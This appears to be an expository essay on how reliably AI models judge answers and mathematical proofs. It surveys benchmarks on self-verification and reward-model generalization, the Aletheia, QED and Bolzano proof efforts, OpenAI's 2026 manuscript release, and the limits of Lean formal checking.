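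Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had each model judge its own. They used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. In mathematics, the smallest models had no gap with nearly every method of judging, although they solved some of the problems. With the more stable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in training. On trivia questions it stayed below one percentage point at every size, presumably because a model that has never learned a fact can neither state nor recognise it.

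The Sudoku result fits less well with the argument from complexity. Wei used Sudoku as an example of an easy check, so it should show a large gap. Yet most models gained nothing from checking their own solutions, even on four-by-four puzzles. Among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, improved, from about 9% of puzzles solved unaided to about 26% after filtering. Song and colleagues guess, after the fact, that most models' training data contained many examples of mathematics being checked but hardly any of Sudoku. If they are right, a model's skill at checking depends less on how easy the check is in theory than on how common that kind of check is in its training data. This supports the optimists where the criterion is common in the training data, as it is for proofs, but it also means that they can't rely on complexity theory to show that a model will check well.

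The same experiments tested a loop in which a model learns from the answers it approves. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of the model's size. The trained models did better than before when they had a few attempts at each question, but worse when they had many, because their answers had become less varied. This may have happened because the judge failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training removed them. Unprecedented solutions are rare by definition, so this kind of loop may make a system less inventive by discarding them.

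### Marking hard proofs

A more demanding test is to mark every step of a long argument. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions and collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of the time. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, relied on something the solution had not justified, or built on an earlier mistake. By that standard, 1,080 steps (58%) were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were flawless.

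Each model then graded its own solutions. On all but a few problems, it judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model whose work it checks.

This comparison is a weak test of a judge, though. A judge that passes every step without reading it agrees with the experts on exactly the correct steps, so its verification rate equals the writer's solve rate. A judge exceeds that rate if it rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones. Suppose 58 of 100 steps are correct. A judge that rejects ten incorrect steps and two correct ones agrees with the experts on 66 steps, compared with the writer's 58. But it also passes 32 of the 42 incorrect steps, any one of which is enough to invalidate a proof.

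Balanced accuracy is a better measure. It averages the share of good items that a judge accepts and the share of bad items that it rejects, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%, and so does one that guesses. The figures below cover each model's judgments of solutions by all three models.

| Judge | Single steps | Whole solutions | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
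| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |

The averages don't separate accepting bad steps from rejecting good ones. Weak judges in this test seldom rejected good work and failed because they approved nearly everything. The two summary scores that Pandit and colleagues publish for Claude Sonnet 4 imply that it accepted about 97% of the good steps but also about 56% of the bad ones. The same calculation for GPT-4.1, an older model, implies that it accepted about 86% of the bad steps.

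The hopeful result also had exceptions when models judged their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching its own errors than those of the other two models. Gemini's errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch, so the difficulty may come from the errors themselves as much as from any bias. Claude Sonnet 4 missed most errors by the two stronger models, and its own errors were the easiest for all three judges to catch.

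For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded in one proof that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they agreed at a single point. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model from ByteDance, was judging the proof and accepted this step without mentioning the gap. Textbooks teach that one example does not prove a general claim, so the rule was almost certainly in the judge's training data, but the judge did not apply it to this proof.

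Later models do better, but not perfectly. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on AI-written olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When judges accepted bad proofs, they often repeated the flawed reasoning and agreed with it, or filled a gap with an argument of their own and gave the proof credit for it. Filling gaps is easy to understand in a model trained to be helpful, but it would be especially risky with a new method, where the missing step may be the whole difficulty.

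The models' verdicts depended heavily on how the instructions were worded, even though the criterion was always whether the proof was correct. One prompt requiring a strict step-by-step check reduced false acceptances to nearly zero for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs. It cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points.

Naik and colleagues then had an AI agent search for better prompts. It found twelve that checked proofs in different ways. One told the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Between them, the prompts enabled a mid-sized open model to catch all but a few of 140 known errors, while the strictest single prompt caught 108. A later version combined twelve judgments and accepted a proof only if at least eight were favourable. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%.

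These results suggest that small models can judge correctness better than they do by default. But the agent tuned its prompts on olympiad proofs with known errors, and the researchers tested those prompts on more olympiad proofs. A team judging a new kind of argument would have no collection of known errors to tune prompts on.

### Better writers make less visible mistakes

In these tests, the errors that were harder to detect came from stronger models. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined this pattern using 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both writer and judge, on twelve benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Every model wrote 64 answers to each problem. The judges saw a balanced sample of correct and incorrect answers, but not the reference answer.

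Judges accepted correct answers at similar rates whether a weak or a strong model had written them, but they caught far fewer of the strong models' wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger models fail mainly on harder problems, which could alone explain the difference, so Zhou and colleagues compared the answering models only on problems that all of them had sometimes got wrong.

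The case studies suggest that weak models' errors are easier to catch because weak models contradict themselves. A solution may state one value and use another three lines later, and a judge can notice this without understanding the problem. A strong model that overlooks a case early on will usually reason consistently from there to a wrong answer, so the judge has to notice the missing case. This is covariate shift again, because inconsistency accompanies errors in weak models' work but is largely absent from strong models' work.

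A hypothetical example shows how this affects filtering. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers, whoever wrote them. A weak writer gets 40 answers out of 100 right, and the judge accepts 32% of the wrong ones, so about 19 wrong answers get through. A strong writer gets 80 right, but the judge accepts 83% of the wrong ones, so about 17 get through. The strong writer makes a third as many mistakes, but nearly as many reach the user. Filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 66% for the weak writer, but only from 80% to 82% for the strong one.

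A judge can help less when the model writing the answers is stronger. Zhou and colleagues found this with GPT-4o as the judge. On fairly easy mathematics problems, it narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5, but it improved the strongest models' results very little. The stronger model is still the better one to use, but people who saw the judge perform well on an earlier model's outputs may wrongly expect the same protection when a stronger model replaces it.

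When Song and colleagues varied the two roles separately, the gap grew with a more capable judge and shrank with a more capable writer. How the gap changes as AI advances therefore depends on which ability improves faster, and when one model does both jobs, the two effects oppose each other. *Mind the Gap* found that larger base models generally gained more from judging themselves, relative to how much they could still improve. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports nearly the opposite: stronger models became less useful judges of their own answers and more useful judges of answers from other model families. It attributes this to models favouring solutions that resemble their own reasoning, a preference that later training in reasoning can strengthen. Both findings may be true, since *Mind the Gap* tested base models, which had not had that training.

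Using a judge from another family is therefore a sensible precaution. It is less helpful if both families have learned the same wrong idea.

Judges also rejected more *correct* answers as problems got harder. The case studies suggest that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results rather than checking the answer they were given. A judge that does this will tend to mark a correct answer wrong if it can't solve the problem. People would most like to use a model's judgment in exactly this situation, when the answer is better than anything the judge could have written. For hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and judges with greater problem-solving ability did little better.

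The models in these experiments are now old, and the main tests did not use reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. However, Zhou and colleagues found that the effect of the writer's strength also held for reasoning models. Longer reasoning does improve judging. In *Hard2Verify*, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 75 on a combined measure of marking steps at its highest reasoning setting, up from 61 at its lowest. Taking a majority vote over many quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss model did not meaningfully improve results.

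### Recognising a fact and stating it

Researchers can use facts to trace the gap to its source, because they can control whether and how often a model has seen each one. For *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact and tested the models throughout training. One question required the model to name the cure, and others required it to judge whether a proposed cure was right.

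Every model went through a period when it could reliably judge a proposed answer but could hardly ever supply that answer itself. This gap between judging and producing closed as the models saw the sentences more often, except in one small model, where it lasted to the end. The loss, the usual measure of training progress, fell smoothly throughout and did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

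Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap between recognising the invented facts and stating them. The models soon forgot how to state the facts but could still recognise many of them.

Commercial models showed the same sequence on real data. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For obscure or old events, the models could neither state nor recognise the answer. For events with somewhat better coverage, they could recognise the answer but not state it, and for well-covered events they could do both. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

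The average is 84% for judging and 50% for stating, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Somebody who knows nothing about basketball can judge proposed scores correctly half the time by tossing a coin, and will almost never guess a score correctly. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy a trivial strategy would achieve. This leaves 34 of a possible 50 points for judging, which is still respectable.

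These results seem to conflict with *Mind the Gap*, which found a near-zero gap for trivia. Davidson and colleagues think the gap closed because the earlier models had seen the facts often enough. That may be part of the explanation, but those models answered at most about 41% of the questions correctly, so they clearly had not learned many of the facts well. The task also differed, because in *Mind the Gap* a model judged its own answers. The wrong answers it saw were ones it had found plausible, and they were probably harder to reject than an incorrect score supplied by someone else.

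Sometimes models answer correctly but judge poorly. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new version of an invented fact, the models gave the new answer when asked. But when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one, because nothing in the training data indicated that the old one was now false. Commercial models made a milder form of this mistake with music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A model's judgments can therefore be out of date even when its answers are current, particularly if a standard or fact has changed without anybody stating that the old version no longer applies.

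*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) collected earlier cases in which models seemed better at generating outputs than at understanding them. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered a question about the story with the claim that they had sketched only one. On ten of thirteen language tasks, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 matched or beat people at writing answers but did worse at choosing the right answer from a list. On one summarising task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both conditions.

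The paradox compares models with people, so it doesn't mean that these models were generally worse at judging than at writing. The scores also aren't a guide to current models. The drop from 100% to 19% still matters when interpreting any test of a judge, because the result depends heavily on which wrong answers the testers choose. Davidson and colleagues make the same point by noting that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

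### What reward models learn instead

None of this shows what a judge has learned when it gets the answers right. Clymer, Baker and colleagues designed tests for this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (2023). They trained reward models to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better, then tested them on a different kind of material. They built 69 such pairings of training and test material, and mostly used LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta.

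A reward model trained only on Python programming instructions picked the better response to questions about US history 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It initially seemed to have learned what following an instruction means and applied that to an unrelated subject.

Other tests used cases where following an instruction conflicted with things that usually go with it. In one simplified example, the task is to name an animal that barks without writing in capitals, although anyone who uses capitals will receive $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often gave a higher score to the response in capitals, which broke the instruction but earned the money. They also scored accurate answers higher when the instruction explicitly called for an inaccurate one, and gave higher scores to responses that repeated common human misconceptions.

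Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to favour a kind of person who often appears in internet text and is helpful, agreeable and interested in rewards. In ordinary training examples, that person's answer is usually the same as the answer that obeys the instructions. This can remain true when the subject changes from Python to history, which explains how a model with the wrong criterion could score 84%.

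Clymer and colleagues tested this with a baseline that had no training on instructions and chose whichever response the language model rated as more probable text. The trained reward model agreed with this baseline on 70% of the new examples but with the correct verdict on only 66%. The models were capable of judging most of the new material, since they did so nearly perfectly once they had trained on examples of it. They also relied on probability hardly any more when it had been a better shortcut in training, which suggests that the training data had not taught them to use it. The remaining explanation is that features common in ordinary text stand out to a model, so it learns them first in training. They consider their evidence for this explanation weak.

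The researchers put the 15 hardest changes into a benchmark and tried seven ways of training or prompting the judge. Even the best method, which reads the verdict from the model's internal activity, did about as well as guessing, or worse, on six of the 15. The researchers chose these changes for their difficulty, so the result doesn't estimate how often evaluators fail in general. Larger models did better when the subject changed, but on average they did no better on the tests that separated instruction-following from the features that usually accompany it.

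Newer tests have found weaknesses related to those of the 2023 models. These tests usually report pairwise accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow a stated goal. It includes four responses to each question, written in different styles, and a request that suits each response. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for the legal meaning, while a longer, casual one suits a community workshop for teenagers. A model can't rely on a general sense of quality, because the same response can be right for one request and wrong for another. Three recent reward models in the Skywork family scored between 65% and 70%.

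Changes to the responses also reduce accuracy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Some of that drop is probably justified, since random words make good answers worse. Translating the questions into other languages lowered accuracy by only two points. This supports the optimists, since the answers people want don't depend much on the language of the question.

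*Rewarding DINO* (2026) reports a much sharper failure in robotics. Its model looks at images of a robot and scores the robot's progress on a task. After training on opening a drawer but not on closing one, the model had a pairwise accuracy of 0.93 on familiar tasks but only 0.51 on closing the drawer, which is about chance. Most of the drop came from random movements, which the model credited with progress when they deserved a score of almost exactly zero. It still ranked progress fairly well on expert demonstrations, so a test that used only competent demonstrations would have missed most of the problem. The training set was small, and a larger system might cope better.

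### Training on easy problems to judge hard ones

If people can label only easy cases, they need judges that learn from those and still work on hard ones. There is a good argument that judges should do this better than solvers. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of a maze. A model that has learned to solve small mazes may fail on a large one, because the search is longer and has more dead ends. A judge of finished paths only has to check that each move is legal and that the path reaches the exit, and a larger maze just requires more of the same checks.

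GENIES offers some support. After training on easy visual puzzles, which involve working out the rule behind a grid of shapes, LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to much harder ones 75% of the time. That is well above guessing, but an error on one puzzle in four is too many to trust the model's judgment with anything important.

The evidence from mathematics is less encouraging. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, not just the result. It scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, an earlier test that used mostly easier problems and solutions by weaker models. When Pandit and colleagues gave it the same task on *Hard2Verify*, it scored 37.3. The problems were harder and the models writing the solutions were stronger, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop, but both changes will often occur together in real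 use.

A move through a wall looks the same in every maze, but an advanced proof uses kinds of inference that never occur in an elementary one. For example, a line may depend on whether a theorem applies to infinite sets, which a judge trained on school algebra has never had to check. Training on easy cases should therefore work best where hard cases contain more steps of the same kinds, as in a fully formal proof, and less well where they need a new kind of check.

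### Answers that somebody already knows

Researchers can score a judge only if they know the right verdict, which limits how new the test material can be. The experts who labelled *Hard2Verify* worked from official solutions to the competition problems. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its final result matched a known one, even if luck or bad reasoning had produced it. The invented facts in *The Future of Facts* were new, but they took a familiar form, "X cures Y", and the models had learned them before judging them.

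Olympiad problems are difficult for nearly everyone, but they are designed so that a talented student can solve them in a few hours with standard methods. A few of the solutions in these datasets may be proofs that the organisers had not thought of, but even these use techniques that appear in thousands of published solutions. None of the tests isolates proofs whose central idea was absent from the judge's training data. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own tasks. A model could succeed on all of them by imitating human judgments, so a training method that works there may not work on tasks that no person can judge.

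A judge's failures on familiar problems are better evidence of how it will handle new ones than its successes are. If it accepts an olympiad solution that treats one example as a general proof, we have little reason to expect it to do better when the mathematics is also new. But a judge that scores 90% on olympiad proofs may get part of that score by recognizing familiar patterns, and a benchmark of familiar material can't measure how much. Open problems are a harder test because nobody has a reference solution when the model gives its verdict.

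## What happened when AI systems judged their own new proofs?

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved conjectures, which Thomas Bloom has catalogued on a public website since 2023. In December 2025, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities gave an AI system all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The system, Aletheia, runs on Google's Gemini model and includes a verifier that checks arguments written in ordinary mathematical prose. The team used the verifier to choose which answers mathematicians should review. It had no reference solutions to compare them with, but its standard, that each step must follow from earlier ones, dates back to ancient Greece.

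*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier passed 212 answers. Human mathematicians then graded them. Mathematicians who mostly worked in other areas made a quick first pass, and specialists later vetted the 27 remaining candidates. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, meaning that they validly proved something the wording of the problem allowed. Of those 63, only 13 (6.5% of the 200) were "meaningfully correct", which also required them to address the problem Erdős had in mind, and the other 50 (25%) were only technically correct.

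These figures give a minimum for the verifier's false acceptance rate. If Aletheia produced one final answer per problem and all 488 answers the verifier didn't pass were wrong, then the verifier passed 137 of 625 flawed answers, or 22%. If some of the 488 were right, there were fewer flawed answers and the rate was higher. Aletheia can revise an answer several times before the verifier passes it, so the rate for single drafts may have been quite different.

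### The right proof of the wrong statement

Most of the 50 technically correct answers went wrong because they used a different definition from the one intended. Some mathematical terms have several accepted meanings. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two ways of combining sequences of numbers. Bloom's site specifies which meaning applies, but nobody had given Aletheia those conventions, so it often chose another valid meaning, which made many of the problems trivial. In other cases, the site's version of a problem contained a copying error, or Erdős had left out a condition.

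Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution to Problem 75, but outside experts then told Feng and colleagues that the listed problem was not the intended one. The site had transcribed it accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated his own question there.

Nobody in that chain made a logical mistake after the question was posed, but the statement Aletheia proved did not express what the person who posed the problem meant. Checking the steps more carefully can't fix this. A perfect logic checker would have removed all 137 flawed answers, but only 13 of the remaining 63, about 21%, would have addressed the intended problem.

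To judge what Erdős meant by a question, the experts had to consult his other writings, the customs of the field and each other, because a proof doesn't contain that information. Feng and colleagues found that judging his intention and searching for earlier solutions were both much harder than checking the mathematics.

Even validity left some room for dispute. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051, which justified an important deduction only by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". Four thought this was standard enough, but the fifth thought it too loose and marked the solution wrong. They debated it without reaching agreement, and the team eventually used the answer from a different run. All five knew the criterion of validity, but it doesn't specify how much a proof may leave to the reader, which mathematicians normally settle by custom.

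In nine of the 13 good cases, the supposedly open problem already had a solution in the literature. Aletheia had located five of these solutions and apparently rediscovered the other four. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. The experts judged that none of the four remaining results would make a research paper by itself, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes such problems as low-hanging fruit. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is therefore not a success rate for proving open conjectures, because it counts retrieved solutions as successes and already solved problems as open.

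The 137 failures are more worrying for whether judgment carries over to new artifacts because the verifier was mostly checking arguments built from known methods, and it still passed many that were broken. Its successes are correspondingly little evidence of how it would handle a method nobody had used. Problem 1051 is the best candidate for an exception because Feng and colleagues could find no earlier human argument that directly inspired the solution, although the solution also relied on a classical criterion.

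### When few candidates are right

A much better verifier than Aletheia's can still accept more wrong proofs than right ones. If a system writes 1,000 candidate proofs and 20 are right, a verifier that accepts 90% of the right proofs and 5% of the wrong ones will accept 18 right proofs and 49 wrong ones. Only 27% of the proofs it accepts are right.

This checker has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, higher than any judge achieved in the tests on competition problems described earlier. It disappoints because wrong proofs outnumber right ones by 49 to 1, so a small share of them is still a large number. In general:

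share of accepted proofs that are right = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the share of candidates that are right, t is the share of right ones that the checker passes, and f is its false acceptance rate. In this example, lowering f helps much more than raising t. If the checker passed every right proof but still passed 5% of the wrong ones, the share of passed proofs that are right would rise only from 27% to 29%. If it instead cut its false acceptance rate to 0.5%, it would pass about five wrong proofs alongside the 18 right ones, and that share would rise to about 79%.

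Harder problems undo such gains. If only two candidates in 1,000 are right, the improved checker is back at about 27%, even though the checker itself hasn't changed. A verifier that was reliable on moderately hard problems may therefore be unreliable on the famous ones, even if novelty doesn't affect its judgment at all.

A second check helps only if the second checker makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent checks, each with a 5% false acceptance rate, would both pass a wrong proof only once in 400 times. They would both pass 81% of the right ones, so about 87% of the proofs that survived would be right. If the second checker makes the same mistakes as the first, it rejects nothing more, and the share stays at 27%. Two copies of one model are much closer to making the same mistakes than to being independent.

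### QED and Bolzano

An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *QED* that, in their earliest attempts to build the open-source system of that name, a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. The same model wrote each proof and then checked it in a separate call. They attribute the missed flaws to habits of reasoning shared by the two calls, since the checking call had no record of the earlier reasoning.

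Their later verifier checks a proof in stages. It first compares the claim proved with the original problem word by word, and fails the proof if any condition or conclusion has changed. The team added this check because models sometimes proved a weaker theorem, or a special case, and presented it as the original. The verifier then looks for missing parts, checks each citation against its source, and examines how the argument divides into smaller claims. It reads the proof line by line only if the proof passes all these checks.

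The citation check addresses a difficulty that rarely comes up in competition problems. Research proofs rely on published theorems, and even strong models got a high percentage of their citations wrong, sometimes by inventing a theorem or misstating a real one. If an argument follows correctly from a lemma that doesn't exist, a judge who sees only the proof can't detect the error.

Seven experts or groups of experts contributed 18 research projects for which they knew of no solution. QED solved five without human guidance, for roughly $50 to $1,000 each. The experts said three of the five were comparable to work published in established specialist journals. In the runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for checking, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts upheld all 17.

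An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but that figure is the share of accepted proofs that were wrong. The verifier's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong proofs it accepts, depends on the other 197 candidates. If all of them were wrong, a checker with a 5% false acceptance rate would have accepted about ten, so QED's verifier was almost certainly stricter than that. A checker with a 0.5% rate would have accepted about one, so the result is consistent with a rate of either 0.5% or zero.

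Seventeen is also a small sample. If only 90% of the proofs the verifier accepts are correct, 17 in a row would still be correct about one time in six. The 17 were probably not independent tests either, because the system completed only five projects. And the experts reviewed only accepted proofs, so nobody knows how many correct ones the verifier rejected.

Still, this is a far better record than Aletheia's, and the improvement didn't come from using a different model for verification, because GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs. The structured checks probably explain much of the difference. When An and colleagues removed some of QED's requirements on two probability problems, the prover returned to an old fault, working out the easier half of the result and only sketching the harder half. They didn't test how removing the requirements affected the verifier's error rate, though, and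 some of the improvement may come from GPT-5.5 being newer than the model behind Aletheia.

A larger experiment relied on looser judgments. Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, extracted about 3,800 open problems from papers in combinatorics and theoretical computer science. In each round, a model worked on a problem, then a verifier criticised its attempt and decided what to keep in the notes for later rounds. The system flagged 485 outputs as promising, and the researchers estimate that it solved 214 of the problems.

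Most of that total depends partly on other language models' judgments of whether the proofs were correct and answered the source paper's question. Researchers who wrote the source papers commented on many results, and Zámečník and colleagues take this feedback as a sign that the estimates are reasonable. They may well be right, but the total is partly circular as evidence about whether AI systems can judge new proofs, because it already assumes that some of those judgments were correct.

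The researchers used a stricter count for papers from STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The system flagged 41 outputs from 420 problems. The researchers checked four carefully and sent them to the papers' authors, who confirmed all four but had reviewed only the main idea in two. Four is therefore a minimum, since the other 37 have not been shown to be wrong. In the other three collections, the researchers estimated that the system solved between 36% and 70% of flagged problems, but the difference may be due more to how they counted than to how well the system worked.

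One of the four results shows why how easily a solution can be checked depends on the kind of evidence available. The source paper concerned finding where a bowl-shaped polynomial is zero or below. Bolzano constructed such a polynomial in two variables, with fractions as coefficients, that is zero or below at exactly one point, and that point is irrational. The solution therefore can't be written as a pair of fractions for someone else to plug in, so a checker has to follow an argument that the point exists.

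Bolzano's notes also create a risk. If the verifier, itself a language model, accepts a false lemma, later rounds can build on it and repeat it with growing confidence. In the cycle of generating, selecting and accumulating that Byrnes described, the false lemma is a bad selection that becomes a premise for later work. A person reading the last round's proof would find it listed among the established facts.

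First Proof avoids some of these difficulties because its ten research-level problems came from specialists who had already solved them, so somebody knows an answer to each problem and what it was meant to ask. At least a couple had been open for years before their authors found solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten and acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. *From Solvers to Research* notes that First Proof has also released referee reports. Because they give reasons, these reports are better for testing AI judges than a count of right and wrong answers. A judge can reject a bad proof for a bad reason, for example by objecting to a sound step and missing the broken one.

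### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger set of results than any of these efforts had produced. An unreleased model had written 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems across most areas of mathematics. OpenAI told reporters that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company had tried about 4,000 problems in all. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

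The release included a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had ruled out only a thin sliver. It also included a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. These proofs are far more significant than Aletheia's answers, but their methods aren't always unfamiliar. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, along with a new sieve.

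The following day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A wrong plus or minus sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

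None of the three withdrawn papers had been formalised, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works on formal proofs. The post puts the share of papers that came with some Lean code at around 45%. The withdrawals are only weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors, because all three had a single cause, and a single error was more likely than not to fall among the papers without Lean code by chance. A stronger reason to expect Lean to catch a sign error is that a proof with the wrong sign would normally fail to compile.

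The withdrawals also show that an error rate per paper understates the damage one mistake can do, because new results may rest on other new results. The proof about equations and fractions relies on two other papers from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Four other papers cite the zeta result. A reader who wants to trust one manuscript may therefore have to trust several.

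The model failed on roughly 3,600 problems. If each failure had produced a plausible but wrong proof, a checker with a 5% false acceptance rate would have let about 180 of them into the release. Five weeks later, the number of withdrawn papers was still three. The model may have admitted failure more often than this calculation assumes, or the checker may have accepted far fewer than 5% of the wrong proofs. Some errors may also remain undetected in papers that few people have read closely, and the release notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) warn that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI judgment collapses on new mathematics, because readers would have noticed within days if the system had Aletheia's ratio of flawed to sound answers.

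### What Lean checks and what it leaves open

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof, and Lean's core checks that the proof establishes the statement, even if the method is new. The core can have bugs, and in the summer of 2026 Lean's developers dealt with one that affected its soundness. An author can also leave a gap by typing "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean flags these gaps, so they are easy to check for.

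Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic asked the man who wrote the Xena post to look at the company's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the proof compiled.

Lean can't tell whether the statement is the one that people care about. The same post gives a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a careless version in Lean might read:

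for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but nobody could prove it, so the author would eventually notice the mistake.

A slip in the other direction gives no such warning. Erdős problem 728 asks, roughly, whether a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)! for infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In the wording on Bloom's site, a and b had to be at least a small fixed fraction of n, and their sum had to exceed n by more than a constant times log n. Read literally, the question has a one-line answer. If a = n, both expressions equal n!b!, so the first divides the second for any b.

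Erdős can hardly have meant that. The natural fix is to require a and b to stay well below n too, but Erdős died in 1996, so this is a guess about what he intended. GPT-5.2 Pro solved a nontrivial version using methods close to earlier human work, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, wrote the proof in Lean. Lean would also have certified the one-line answer. So a formal proof of "problem 728" establishes that the stated version is true, but it takes a historical judgment to say whether Erdős meant that version.

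The two examples differ in how easily the error is noticed, which affects how far the result can be trusted. The search for a proof exposes a misstatement that makes a theorem false. But when a misstatement makes the theorem easier, the search succeeds sooner and the finished proof looks like a real success. Most of Aletheia's 50 empty solutions were of this second kind. A system that tries thousands of problems will solve a disproportionate number of the ones that someone accidentally made easy.

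A simpler mismatch was common in the OpenAI papers. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, and had apparently published whatever formal work was ready. But a reader who saw only a "Lean" label beside the title could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been formally checked. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena still described such checks as incomplete for many of the papers, but saw no reason to expect them to fail.

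The difficulty of the comparison depends on which definitions the statement needs. It is easy for the zeta result, because the statement takes nine lines and uses a definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have carefully checked. It is much harder for the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Mathlib lacks some of the required concepts, so the formal statement alone needs more than 10,000 additional lines, before any proof.

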